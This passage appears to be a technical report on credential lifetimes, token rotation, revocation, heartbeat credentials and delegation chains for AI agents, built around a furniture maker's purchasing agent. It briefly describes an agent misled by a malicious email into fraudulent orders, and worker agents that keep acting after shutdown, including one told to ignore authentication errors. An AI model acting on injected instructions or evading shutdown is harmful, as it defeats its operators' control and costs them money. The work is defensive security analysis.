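2. **An administrator describes the program.** She registers an entry that gives the purchasing agent a name, such as spiffe://furniture.example/purchasing-agent, and lists the properties by which to recognise it.
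3. **The agent asks for an identity.** It contacts the local process without presenting a password. The local process finds out for itself which program is calling, for example from its user account, its container image or its service account in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines.
4. **The agent receives its SVID.** If the properties match the entry, the local process gives the agent an SVID that the server has signed.

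The checks in the first and third steps are called attestation. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF TAG Security, a group that reviews open-source cloud software, describes them as covering both the infrastructure a program runs on and how the program came to be running there. They don't cover what the program is doing. If a malicious email has misled the purchasing agent into ordering a forklift, the agent still has the same user account and container image, so it still gets its SVID.

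SVIDs come in two main forms. An X509-SVID is a certificate like a website's, and the agent uses a matching private key to prove the certificate is its own. A JWT-SVID is a signed token with an audience and an expiry date, and anyone who copies it can use it. According to Evertrust, a certificate-management company, a program receives new X509-SVIDs over a connection it keeps open to the local process, but requests a JWT-SVID for a particular audience.

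The default lifetimes are in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*:

| Credential | Default lifetime |
|---|---|
| X509-SVID | 1 hour |
| JWT-SVID | 5 minutes |
| Join token, which can admit a new machine | 10 minutes |
| The server's signing key | 24 hours |

The one-hour lifetime of an X509-SVID and the five-minute lifetime of a JWT-SVID fit what a thief could do with each. A thief who copies an X509-SVID can't use it without the private key, but can use a copied JWT-SVID as it is, at least with the relying party it names.

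The 24-hour figure matters if somebody steals the server's signing key. The thief could then sign SVIDs in any program's name and replace each one as it expired. The short lifetime of an SVID gives no protection against this, because the thief could continue until relying parties stopped trusting the key.

### Rotation before expiry

An agent would lose access if its certificate expired before the replacement arrived. To prevent this, SPIRE by default replaces an X509-SVID halfway through its lifetime, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. For a one-hour certificate, that leaves 30 minutes to deal with any failure. SPIRE's local process normally contacts the server every five seconds. If the server stops responding, the process waits longer after each failed attempt, up to about four minutes, which still allows several more tries before the certificate expires.

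The old certificate stays valid for 30 minutes after the agent stops using it. Someone who steals the current certificate and its key at a random moment has 30 to 60 minutes to use them, with an average of 45.

Organisations that want to survive a longer outage can set SPIRE's availability target, which is the amount of time that should be left on a certificate when its replacement is due. The target must be at least 24 hours, and the certificate must last at least 12 hours longer than the target, so the setting only works with certificates that last 36 hours or more. With a 72-hour certificate and a 48-hour target, the local process renews after 24 hours, and the agent can keep working through a two-day outage. However, a thief who copies a new certificate and its key has three days to use them instead of one hour. The setting does not apply to JWT-SVIDs.

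Administrators can also change the lifetimes, for all programs or for one. SPIRL, a commercial system that also issues SPIFFE identities, has a policy setting that allows JWT-SVID lifetimes from 1 to 168 hours. The minimum is 12 times SPIRE's default, and the maximum, a week, is slightly longer than the lifetime of Let's Encrypt's short-lived website certificates. How long a stolen JWT-SVID would work therefore depends heavily on the product and its settings.

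### Which thefts rotation and key binding stop

A stolen refresh token is much more useful to a thief than a five-minute access token, because the thief can keep exchanging it for new access tokens until the refresh token or the furniture maker's grant expires.

Refresh-token rotation makes each refresh token usable only once. Whenever the agent renews its access token, the issuer also returns a new refresh token and stops accepting the old one. Suppose a thief copies the agent's refresh token at 10:01 and immediately exchanges it for a new access token and refresh token. At 10:05 the agent tries to renew with its own copy, which the thief has already used. The issuer can't tell which is the real agent, but the reuse shows that two parties have had the same token. The issuer can then refuse further renewals to both, and the buyer has to approve the agent again.

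Shorter-lived access tokens trigger this alarm sooner because the agent renews more often. With five-minute tokens, the agent next renews at most five minutes after the theft. If the thief obtains a new access token just before then, it works for only five more minutes. The thief therefore loses access within about 10 minutes, compared with about two hours if access tokens last an hour.

The alarm depends on the real agent trying to renew. If the furniture maker has switched the agent off without cancelling the grant, a thief with the latest refresh token can keep renewing without triggering the alarm. False alarms can also happen, because the agent may resend its old refresh token if the issuer's reply gets lost on the network. Two copies of the agent that share a refresh token can also cause false alarms, so an organisation that runs several copies in parallel should give each copy its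 own token.

Key binding prevents the theft from succeeding at all, provided the thief doesn't also have the key. With DPoP, the agent signs a fresh statement for every call. The other common method, mutual TLS, does the work when the connection opens:

1. The agent presents a certificate to the issuer and proves that it holds the matching private key.
2. The issuer puts a hash of the certificate into the access token.
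3. The agent opens its connection to the supplier with the same certificate and again proves that it holds the key.
4. The supplier hashes the certificate from the connection and refuses the token if the result differs from the hash inside it.

An X509-SVID could serve as the certificate an access token is tied to, if both the issuer and the supplier accepted it. When SPIRE replaced the certificate after half an hour, a token tied to the old one would not match a connection opened with the new one, even if the token had four minutes left. The agent would then request another token. If access tokens lasted a day, the certificate's lifetime would limit how long they could be used.

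Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, updated OAuth's security advice in the light of experience since 2012. In this guidance from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), key binding and audience restriction are separate defences against the misuse of stolen access tokens. They cover different cases:

| What the thief has | What helps | What the thief can still do |
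|---|---|---|
| The authorization code | PKCE | Nothing without the agent's secret |
| An access token, copied at the supplier it was meant for | Expiry, or key binding | Use an unbound token at that supplier until it expires |
| An access token, copied at another supplier | The audience check, or key binding | Use an unbound token at that other supplier until it expires |
| The refresh token | Rotation, or key binding | With rotation alone, obtain access tokens until the real agent next renews |
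| The refresh token and the private key | Rotation | The same, because the thief can pass the key check |
| Control of the agent's machine | None of these | Use the agent's own tokens and keys while the access lasts |

WorkOS advises developers to use mutual TLS or DPoP for access tokens. For public clients, its guide requires refresh tokens to be either bound to a key or rotated. A public client is a program that can't keep a secret, such as an application on a customer's laptop, where anyone with access to the laptop could extract it. A client on a company's own server can keep a secret and has to present it when renewing a token, so a thief would need both the secret and the refresh token.

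### Lifetime rules in agent protocols

In its rules on token theft, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires issuers to rotate the refresh tokens of public clients, but states only that they "should" issue short-lived access tokens. In technical standards, "should" means a strong recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. The document doesn't set a maximum lifetime for "short-lived" tokens, so an issuer could make them last a day without breaking a definite limit.

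The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol only recommended that servers enforce token expiration and rotation. The current text is more specific but still has two gaps.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Agents that start a tool on their own machine and talk to it directly, without HTTP, should not follow MCP's authorization rules. They should instead take their credentials from the environment, usually from settings on the computer. The rules set no lifetime for these credentials, so one could easily be a password that never expires.

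MCP's core specification uses bearer tokens, and its list of underlying standards includes neither DPoP nor mutual TLS. A token's lifetime therefore matters more than it would if the token were bound to a key, but MCP sets no figure for it.

The figures from other systems have very different standing:

| System | Lifetime | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth bearer tokens (2012 standard) | 1 hour or less | Recommendation |
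| MCP access tokens | "Short-lived", with no number | Recommendation |
| SPIRE X509-SVIDs | 1 hour | Default, which an administrator can change |
| SPIRE JWT-SVIDs | 5 minutes | Default, which an administrator can change |
| SPIRL JWT-SVIDs | 1 to 168 hours | Range that one policy setting accepts |

Only the SPIRL setting has an upper limit enforced by the software, which is one week. Defaults probably keep lifetimes shorter than recommendations do, because an administrator who changes nothing gets five minutes or an hour, whereas with MCP someone has to choose the lifetime.

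### The 2025 comparison of agent protocols

The lack of firm limits is not peculiar to MCP. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, compared three protocols that let AI agents work with each other. A2A, which Google introduced, lets one agent hand tasks to another. ACP, the Agent Communication Protocol, does a similar job through conventional web requests. CORAL adds payments on a blockchain. The researchers checked each protocol against a list of 14 weaknesses, and the first was a missing limit on token lifetime:

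| Protocol | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Vulnerable | Nothing enforces expiry, and some tokens last for hours |
| CORAL | Partly protected | Tokens last 24 hours by default, but session identifiers may outlast their timeouts |
| ACP | Partly protected | The guidelines recommend short-lived tokens, but enforcement is optional |

Louck and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking agent on public Wi-Fi. An attacker who intercepts its token could alter flights or add payments days after the session ended. In their view, none of the three protocols reliably prevents this, because deployers can leave tokens valid for too long.

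The evidence for the ratings is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers rated A2A from earlier publications and did not test it. They mention short-lived tokens when describing A2A, so their complaint is that nothing enforces a limit, and A2A tokens may well be short-lived in practice. They attacked a running CORAL server, but their final results list its token lifetime as a theoretical weakness that they could not test. They simulated ACP, but did not measure how long a token kept working in any of the attacks they report on it. They also file the problem under the wrong entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, one that concerns a security setting for browser cookies. The neighbouring entry, CWE-613, covers sessions that don't expire soon enough.

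The paper is therefore good evidence that the designers of these protocols left the choice of token lifetime to whoever deploys the protocols. It does not show how long tokens last in real deployments, or how often anyone has exploited a long-lived one.

Its experiments show more about what has to work before expiry can help. The ACP simulation used only part of the signature checking, to imitate a careless deployment, and attackers were able to replay old messages. CORAL blocked every replay, because its server accepted a message only if it belonged to an active connection.

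CORAL failed earlier, when clients connected. Clients are supposed to present a session identifier and a private access key, but in all 50 trials the server opened a connection for a client with the right identifier and the wrong key. It also admitted clients under invented agent names in all 50 trials. An attacker who knew the identifier could read the session's traffic without a valid key, so a shorter key lifetime would not have kept the attacker out.

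## Renewal and the grant behind it

Cutting the purchasing agent's token lifetime from five minutes to one would not shorten the agent's 90 days of authority as long as the issuer kept renewing the tokens.

A short credential lifetime gives the issuer a regular chance to refuse renewal. This limits the agent only if the issuer is able to refuse and something prompts it to.

### Two expiry dates

Kerberos, a login system from MIT, has long put two expiry dates on a single credential, called a ticket. Kohl (1989), in *Proposal for long-lived revocable tickets*, wanted a long computation to keep using network services without the risk of a thief stealing an equally long-lived ticket. At the time, nobody could revoke a Kerberos ticket.

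Kohl proposed that each ticket carry a final date and a much shorter local lifetime, such as eight hours. Before the local lifetime ran out, the client would show the ticket to the issuer and receive a replacement. The issuer would keep a "hot list" of stolen tickets and refuse to renew any ticket on it. The list would stay short because the issuer could delete an entry once the longest local lifetime had passed. By then the stolen ticket would have expired, and an expired ticket cannot be renewed.

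*RFC 4120*, the Kerberos specification (Neuman et al., 2005), includes renewable tickets of this kind. It also explains why a client shouldn't log in again for each new short-lived ticket, because the client would then have to keep its long-term secret key at hand, which is riskier than keeping a ticket. But the specification says only that the issuer "may" consult a hot list, so an issuer that renews every unexpired ticket without checking one still follows the standard.

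*RFC 8739* (Sheffer, Lopez and colleagues) applies the same idea to Web certificates. A website owner places one order with an end date and sets a lifetime for each certificate. The issuer then publishes a new certificate at regular intervals until the end date or until the owner cancels the order. Ending renewal completely replaces revocation, so the issuer must reject any request to revoke an individual certificate.

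The lifetime in such an order can be misleading, however. To avoid gaps, the issuer must publish each new certificate by the time the current one is halfway through its lifetime, and the new one must work as soon as it appears. Sheffer and colleagues give the example of a ten-day order for four-day certificates, in which the owner has also asked for each start date to be moved three days earlier:

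| Certificate | Works from | Works until |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 January | 14 January |
| 2 | 11 January | 18 January |
| 3 | 15 January | 20 January |

If the owner cancels just after the second certificate appears on 11 January, that certificate works for another seven days. A cancellation therefore takes full effect only when the last credential the issuer has already signed expires, whatever lifetime the order states.

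### What the issuer checks before renewing

The simplest issuer checks only that the refresh token is genuine and has not expired. If the furniture maker loses confidence in the agent on day 40, this issuer cannot take that into account, and the agent can keep buying until day 90.

Before renewing a token, a more careful issuer checks a flag that the furniture maker can set. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes this option, with tokens that last about five minutes and a failed refresh indicating that somebody has revoked the agent's authority. The drawback it mentions is the delay that each refresh adds. Once someone sets the flag, the agent has at most five minutes left, plus any leeway the supplier allows for clock differences.

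Someone or something still has to set the flag. Surapani and colleagues list events that should lead to revocation, some much easier to notice than others. An issuer connected to the furniture maker's own systems could check whether the agent's task has finished, whether someone has changed its model or instructions, or whether an administrator has removed one of its tools. Poisoned memory and injected instructions are harder to catch, and someone has to detect them before the issuer can respond. Surapani and colleagues also distinguish a "suspended" agent from a "retired" one. This distinction suits renewal well, since the issuer can refuse tokens while someone investigates an alarm and start issuing them again if it was false.

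The strictest option is to ask the buyer for fresh approval. Asking for every five-minute token would mean 288 requests a day. At ten seconds each, they would take her 72 hours over the 90 days, and long before that she would be approving them without reading. A weekly request is more realistic, needing only 12 approvals after the original one. The issuer can still check the flag every five minutes.

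The table shows when the agent's authority ends under each arrangement, assuming that the supplier allows no clock leeway and that no token outlasts the latest approval:

| What the issuer checks | The furniture maker decides to stop on day 40 | Everyone forgets about the agent on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the refresh token | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| A flag, every five minutes | Within five minutes of setting the flag | Day 90 |
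| The buyer's approval, every week | Day 42 | Day 42 |
| Both the flag and the approval | Within five minutes of setting the flag | Day 42 |

Unlike a flag, which someone has to set, a requirement for fresh approval stops an agent when nobody acts. It therefore helps much more with forgotten agents than with hijacked ones, because a buyer who hasn't noticed anything wrong will probably approve a hijacked agent for another week.

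### When an agent delegates to another agent

An agent may also pass part of its authority to another agent, which leaves more than one lifetime to track. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) sets out rules for this. The "planes" are the parts of a company's systems where the architecture makes and enforces decisions. One plane is for judging what an agent intends to do, and the other four are for network, identity, device and data controls.

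Tallam describes a capability by four things: the resource, the permitted operation, any conditions, and a time-to-live, which is how long the capability lasts. Suppose the furniture maker delegates to the purchasing agent, which delegates to a second agent that compares prices. Number the members of this chain from 0, and write *K*ᵢ for the capabilities at step *i* and *τ*ᵢ for the time-to-live of a particular capability. The rules are:

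- **No added permissions:** *K*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *K*ᵢ. The price agent can't receive a permission that the purchasing agent lacks.
- **No added time:** *τ*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *τ*ᵢ. The price agent's time-to-live can be shorter than the purchasing agent's but not longer.
- **No open-ended delegation:** every *τ*ᵢ is finite.
- **The whole chain counts:** an agent may use a capability only if it appears, unexpired, at every step.

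The last rule is needed because *τ* is a length of time and the delegations may start at different moments. Suppose the purchasing agent receives 60 minutes of authority at 10:00 and gives the price agent 30 minutes at 10:50. This satisfies the second rule because 30 is less than 60, but the price agent's capability runs until 11:20, while the purchasing agent's ends at 11:00. A supplier that checks the whole chain at 11:05 will refuse the call because the purchasing agent's capability has expired. A supplier that checks only the price agent's expiry time would accept calls until 11:20. It would be safer to compare the expiry times when the purchasing agent delegates.

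For long-running work, Tallam wants a controller to delegate the same capability again at intervals and record each renewal, instead of delegating it once for a long period. An investigator could then see who extended the agent's authority and when. This improves on a 90-day token, but the renewal rule gives the controller no reason to refuse. A controller that renewed automatically every five minutes for 90 days would comply with the rule and leave a complete record of 25,920 renewals, even if nobody had considered whether the agent should keep its authority.

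The evidence for the architecture is also limited. Tallam argues for its main properties without formally proving them. A reference implementation passed its tests of the delegation rules but covers only the core of the policy engine. Tallam leaves evaluation with live agents to later work.

Ending delegated authority early is harder than letting it expire. Some tokens let an agent pass on a narrower set of its permissions without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that if the user then revokes the main agent, there is no clear and immediate way to revoke the tokens further down the chain. One response is to push revocation messages to every service. Another is to make each delegated credential depend on a regular signal from the agent above it.

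### How heartbeat credentials work

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes such a signal. A coding assistant might start 50 smaller agents and give each one an hour-long token. If the operator then shuts down the assistant, the smaller agents become what Deochake calls zombie agents and can keep changing code until their tokens expire.

In the proposed design, the parent agent regularly sends out a signed message, or heartbeat, and its child agents cannot log in anywhere without a recent one:

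1. **Setup.** The parent derives a key for each child from its own keys. It issues the child a credential containing a hash of the parent's public heartbeat key and the child's name. Each relying party stores a copy of that public key.
2. **Heartbeat.** The parent divides time into numbered intervals, normally of ten seconds. In each interval it signs the current number and sends the result to its children.
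3. **Login.** The relying party gives the child a random number. The child signs it together with the latest heartbeat and sends everything back.
4. **Freshness check.** The relying party works out the current interval number from its own clock. It refuses the child if the heartbeat is more than three intervals old.
5. **Signature checks.** The relying party confirms that the parent signed the heartbeat, that the credential belongs to that parent, and that the child signed the random number.

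The relying party does all of this without contacting the issuer or the parent. When the parent stops, its heartbeats stop too, and its children lose access without anyone having to send them a message. The longest they can continue is

*W* ≤ *W*max + Δ*h* + *ε*

where *W*max is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δ*h* is the interval between heartbeats, and *ε* is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the relying party's. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, an interval of ten and a clock error of one, the limit is 41 seconds.

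The extra interval comes from rounding. Suppose the parent sends a heartbeat at 10:00:00 and stops a moment later. The relying party counts only whole intervals, so it treats the heartbeat as zero intervals old until 10:00:10 and as three intervals old from 10:00:30 until 10:00:40. The child therefore gets 40 seconds after the parent stops. If the parent had stopped at 10:00:09, the child would have had 31 seconds.

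Deochake suggests giving the OAuth token a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, since the heartbeat determines when it stops working. The token then needs fewer renewals, but the extra check becomes essential, because a supplier that had installed only ordinary token checks might accept the token for the full 24 hours.

### The test with GPT-4o-mini

To test the design with real agents, Deochake ran five worker agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and had them make continuous tool calls. Deochake then killed the agent that coordinated them:

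| Credentials | Calls after shutdown | Time observed |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour OAuth tokens | 175 | 44.7 seconds, with the tokens still valid |
| Heartbeat credentials | 48 | 11.9 seconds, then no further successful calls |

The workers made about four calls a second in both runs, so the heartbeats affected only when they stopped, not their speed. The observation ended at 175 calls, but at the same rate the workers could have made about 14,000 before their tokens expired.

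The heartbeat run used a 20-second limit. Under the recommended 40-second limit, workers at this speed could make about 160 calls. A chart in the paper makes a more favorable comparison, 175 calls against zero, because it counts heartbeat calls only from the moment access ended.

In another test, a worker was instructed to ignore authentication errors and keep going. With only application-level guardrails, it made 20 successful calls after the shutdown. With heartbeat credentials, it kept trying, but the services refused all ten attempts, so cutting it off did not depend on its willingness to stop.

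Shutdown also worked through several layers of delegation. Deochake killed the top agent in a group of 49, and all 48 others lost access within 16 seconds. In a smaller test with three layers, an agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated limit of eight. Deochake counts this as a pass. The overrun may come from how often the test checked, but the measurements are still less exact than the formula.

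Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on comparing 40 seconds with a one-hour token. The paper also compares against five-minute certificates, where the improvement is 7.5-fold. There may be no improvement over a supplier that checks every token with the issuer, as long as the connection works, because the supplier would learn of the revocation at the next call. The case for heartbeats is strongest when a supplier can't reach the issuer but can still receive calls from the agents.

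Deochake, the paper's only author, works for the security company SentinelOne and ran the benchmarks on one Apple workstation, simulating the longer network distances. Nobody has yet shown how the design behaves across real data centres, and its proofs have not been machine-checked.

### What a heartbeat cannot tell the supplier

A heartbeat shows only that somebody with the parent's key signed a message recently, not that the parent is behaving well. A purchasing agent that has read a malicious email will keep sending heartbeats, and its children will keep placing orders, until someone notices and shuts it down. Deochake acknowledges this and adds the detection time to the total exposure. If the furniture maker takes two hours to notice, the total is just under 121 minutes with heartbeats, compared with 125 minutes with five-minute tokens.

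The design also gives no offline protection if a thief copies the parent's heartbeat key. The thief can sign new heartbeats indefinitely, and stopping the thief requires telling every relying party over the network to reject the key, which is revocation again. Deochake addresses this by keeping the key in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that can sign messages without releasing the key.

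This may not be enough, because malicious software on the parent's machine could ask the enclave to sign heartbeats for future intervals, unless the enclave had a trustworthy clock and refused. Deochake's ordinary software took 0.052 milliseconds to create a heartbeat. At that speed, creating a full day's supply would take less than half a second. The thief could then use these heartbeats after the operator shut the parent down.

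Stopping the heartbeat also has no effect on anything the children obtain that doesn't depend on it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) accepts that heartbeats can limit how long authority survives the loss of a controller, but notes that a token may already have been used to create another token. The new token stops working when the heartbeat stops only if its own relying party checks for a heartbeat.

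### The cost of refusing by default

Any system that stops agents when renewal fails will sometimes stop agents in good standing. With Deochake's recommended settings, a group of such agents freezes after 40 seconds without heartbeats.

Deochake simulated 100 child agents over 100 intervals to see how often lost messages would cause a wrongful refusal. At 10% message loss, 0.15% of login attempts failed. Deochake attributes the low rate to the fact that a child must miss four heartbeats in a row before being refused, but at 10% loss that should happen in only about 0.01% of attempts. The other refusals probably came from new children still waiting for their first heartbeat. In the run with 1% loss, a child was refused even though none ever missed two heartbeats in a row, which fits this explanation.

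The simulation also assumes that messages get lost independently, but a broken network link loses all of them at once, so every agent behind it freezes at the same time. When agents relayed heartbeats to only three others each, about 11% of agents were cut off from the start and never received any, while relaying to five others reached every agent.

One remedy is for the parent to sign some heartbeats in advance. Having three in reserve reduced wrongful refusals from 0.15% to 0.01%. But three spare heartbeats also cover another 30 seconds, so children could keep working for up to 70 seconds after the parent stopped, unless someone also told the relying parties to reject the parent's key. This makes it hard to accept Deochake's view that the reserve improves reliability without weakening safety.

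Clock errors matter more as credential lifetimes shrink. In Deochake's tests, a relying party whose clock ran 30 seconds slow accepted heartbeats for up to 70 seconds instead of 40. A fast clock makes heartbeats expire early, which can lock out agents in good standing. A computer with a slow clock may also reject a new certificate as not yet valid. Sheffer and colleagues suggest setting the certificate's start date earlier, and estimate that five days would cover 97.3% of the computers with slow clocks that they consider.

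The other dependency is on the issuer. During an issuer outage, an agent can keep working only until its current credential expires. The purchasing agent has at most five minutes. A program with SPIRE's default one-hour certificate has between 30 and 60 minutes, because SPIRE renews the certificate halfway through its lifetime.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a database fault in October 2025 made Amazon's Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials, slow and unreliable in the Northern Virginia region. This happened twice, for 88 minutes each time. Some requests may have succeeded, so an agent that kept retrying might have renewed its credentials, but a five-minute token would have left it little time to try before expiring.

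Expired credentials also prolonged part of the outage. Redshift, Amazon's data-warehouse service, runs on clusters of machines whose credentials need regular renewal. When some credentials expired, automatic systems tried to replace the machines, but the outage had made it impossible to start new ones. AWS restored the last of the affected clusters more than 25 hours after the database service recovered.

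Another part of the system shows what can happen when many renewals come at once. Amazon's management software holds short leases on its physical servers and has to renew them every few minutes. Many leases ran out during the fault. When the database came back, the software had so many to re-establish that new attempts timed out before they could finish, and it kept putting them back in the queue. Engineers took about three hours to clear the backlog. A lease isn't a credential, but an issuer with thousands of agents on five-minute tokens could face a similar rush after an outage. Kohl warned in 1989 that short ticket lifetimes could mean many more requests to the issuer.

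Renewal can also fail while the issuer is working normally. Bazel, a Google project that makes tools for building software, lost several of its websites for about 13 hours on 26 December 2025 (Bazel, 2026). The sites shared one 90-day certificate, which had renewed automatically for more than two years. In October the team removed an unused web address that the certificate still covered. The issuer would renew the certificate only if every address on it was reachable, so each attempt from late November failed. Nobody received an alert in the month before the certificate expired.

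The team had planned to set up expiry alerts after an earlier outage of the same kind, but never did. When the certificate expired, many team members were on holiday, and their emergency instructions described a system that no longer existed. The one-month margin was generous, but it didn't help because nobody knew that renewal was failing. An incident report on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, describes a similar failure in June 2026. A group of test websites had expired certificates for more than three weeks because someone had set the monitoring software to ignore certificate errors.

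Bazel's issuer was right to check a condition before renewing and to refuse when the condition failed. But the condition failed for a harmless reason, which will happen more often as issuers check more conditions. For example, if a purchasing agent's issuer checks whether the model has changed, the agent will stop buying after a routine upgrade unless someone updates the issuer's records.

It helps if the agent's operator can tell a deliberate refusal from a fault. Sheffer and colleagues give cancelled orders and orders that have reached their end date separate error codes, so software that gets neither code has reason to suspect a fault. Heartbeats don't carry this information by default, so the supplier can't tell a parent that has lost its network connection from one that the furniture maker has shut down.

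## How much an agent can do before its credential expires

Once an issuer stops renewing an agent's credentials, the agent can use only the ones it already holds. Software can send thousands of requests in five minutes, while a person clicking through a website might send a few dozen, so it helps to convert a credential's remaining lifetime into a number of calls.

### Call rate times remaining lifetime

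If the furniture maker withdraws the grant when the purchasing agent's token has three minutes left, the agent can make at most 360 more calls at two calls a second. In general,

*N* ≤ *r* × (*R* + *s*)

where *N* is the number of calls the supplier accepts after the agent's authority should have ended, *r* is the highest rate at which anyone can make calls with the token, *R* is the time left on it, and *s* is the leeway on the supplier's clock.

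An agent can make the most calls after its grant is withdrawn if the withdrawal comes just after the issuer signs a new token, because *R* is then the whole lifetime. Without leeway, that allows 600 calls on a five-minute token and 7,200 on a one-hour token. Two minutes of leeway adds 240 calls in either case. If the grant is withdrawn at a random moment and the agent replaces each token only when it expires, the average without leeway is half the maximum, or 300 and 3,600 calls.

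Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calls the product of rate and lifetime "velocity vulnerability". The multiplication is elementary, as he acknowledges, but designers of login systems have rarely needed it, because people are slow. The table shows the maximum number of calls at different speeds:

| Calls per second | 1-minute token | 5-minute token | 1-hour token |
|---|---|---|---|
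| 1 (a fast person) | 60 | 300 | 3,600 |
| 2 (the purchasing agent) | 120 | 600 | 7,200 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 360,000 |
| 10,000 (many programs in parallel) | 600,000 | 3 million | 36 million |

If somebody steals the token, *r* should be the supplier's rate limit rather than the agent's usual speed, because a thief can use a bearer token from many machines at once. If the supplier accepts up to 20 calls a second from one customer, a five-minute token allows 6,000 calls, ten times as many as the agent would make at its usual speed. The supplier can therefore reduce the bound by lowering its rate limit, even if the issuer doesn't shorten the token's lifetime.

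The formula counts only calls made with the token. It leaves out the jobs those calls start, which *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* warns may keep running after the token expires.

### When one call does all the harm

Most of the purchasing agent's calls are price checks, which cost the furniture maker nothing. But if a malicious email gets the agent to order €60,000 of oak, the order takes one call and less than a second. Cutting the token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes reduces the maximum number of calls by 92%, but still leaves plenty of time for this order.

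The number of calls is a good measure of harm only if each call does a small and similar amount of damage, as when each reads one customer record. Otherwise the furniture maker also needs to limit what each call can do. If the supplier accepts at most three orders per token and none above €500, the agent can spend at most €1,500 per token, however quickly it orders.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a stricter version. The language model never holds a credential for a payment service or a database. It proposes an action, and a separate program carries it out only if given a token for that exact action, so a token for buying 20 boxes of screws can't be used to buy oak. The token contains a hash of the action, an expiry date, a hash of the data the decision relied on, and a maximum "toll", which caps the reserve the system may set aside against the action's risk. If the data has changed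 or the action would now need a larger reserve, the program can't use the token and must get a new quote, fall back to a safer action or escalate the decision.

This protects against a misled model better than a short lifetime does, as long as whatever approves the action can tell a bad order from a good one. It also requires a decision about every action, which is a lot of work when an agent makes two calls a second. The furniture maker could reserve these tokens for orders and use ordinary five-minute tokens for price checks.

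### Parakhin's simulation

A simpler change is to limit how many times the agent can use each credential. Parakhin credits this idea to the OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* and compares it with three alternatives in a March 2026 simulation.

Parakhin starts from an analogy with computer processors. Each processor keeps its own copies of data from shared memory, and when one processor changes the data, the other copies are out of date. A token is likewise a copy of a permission as it stood when the issuer signed the token. Processor designers have several ways to deal with outdated copies, and he translates them into four ways to end an agent's authority.

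The simulation divides time into steps called ticks. In the scenario with the fastest agent, one agent copies sales data at 100 operations per tick, and the issuer withdraws its permission at the very start. The table gives Parakhin's upper limit for each strategy, where *v* is the agent's speed, and the number of unauthorised operations in the simulation:

| Strategy | When the agent loses access | Upper limit | Result |
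|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | When its 60-tick token runs out | *v* × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Periodic checks | When it next asks the issuer, every 23 ticks | *v* × (network delay + checking interval) | 2,400 |
| Pushed revocation | When the issuer's message arrives, after 5 ticks | *v* × network delay | 500 |
| Use limit | When it has used its credential 50 times | *n*, the number of uses | 50 |

The other two scenarios involve slower agents and some randomness. In the banking scenario, the issuer withdraws permission at tick 100 from a chain of three payment agents, each of which has a 50% chance of acting on any tick. In the anomaly scenario, an agent suddenly speeds up to 12 operations per tick, and a monitoring program notices and revokes its access. Parakhin ran every combination of strategy and scenario ten times. The average numbers of unauthorised operations were:

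| Strategy | Fast agent | Banking | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Periodic checks | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Pushed revocation | 500 | 14.9 | 108 |
| Use limit | 50 | 32.3 | 16 |

Parakhin describes the 120-fold drop from 6,000 to 50 as his central empirical result. He concludes that an agent making more than about ten calls a second should not hold a time-limited credential.

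Parakhin works for Okta, which sells login software. The simulation code, also titled *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, is public under the account name hipvlady. According to its documentation, a commercial version is being developed separately.

### What the simulation adds to the formulas

The fast-agent scenario contains no randomness, so all ten runs give the same result. The program lets an agent perform 100 operations on each of 60 ticks and then counts 6,000 operations. Parakhin takes the perfect match between formula and result as confirmation that the bounds are exact. The match confirms that the code does what the formulas describe, but it is not evidence about how real agents or login systems behave.

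The observed result for periodic checks, 2,400, matches the formula only because Parakhin's comparison uses a network delay of one tick. The scenario's delay is five ticks, so the formula should give 100 × (5 + 23), or 2,800. The result is still within that limit, but the program appears to apply a shorter delay to periodic checks than to pushed revocation. That may also help explain why periodic checks did so well in the anomaly scenario, even though by Parakhin's formulas their upper limit can never be lower than that of pushed revocation.

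The factor of 120 depends on the token lifetime and use limit that Parakhin chose. It is the agent's speed times the token's lifetime, divided by the use limit (100 × 60 / 50). Either a five-tick lifetime or a 600-use limit alone would have reduced it to 10. For the purchasing agent, a 50-use limit is 12 times tighter than a five-minute lifetime and 144 times tighter than a one-hour lifetime.

In the banking scenario, expiry did slightly better than the use limit, which shows how much the settings matter. An agent that acts on half of all ticks uses up a 60-use credential in about 120 ticks, and the tokens in the expiry runs also lasted 120 ticks, so both kinds of credential were due to run out at about the same time. By tick 100 each agent had roughly ten uses or 20 ticks left, which is about 30 operations for three agents in either case. If the issuer had withdrawn permission just after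 signing the tokens, all these figures except those for pushed revocation would have been much higher.

In the anomaly scenario, Parakhin reports a 184-fold advantage for the use limit over expiry. However, the simulation stopped after 300 ticks and the tokens lasted 3,000, so none expired. The 2,950.8 unauthorised operations reported for expiry are 12 operations per tick times the 245.9 ticks left before the simulation ended. If the agent had continued at that rate until its token expired, it would have performed about 35,000 unauthorised operations, and the advantage would have been over 2,000-fold.

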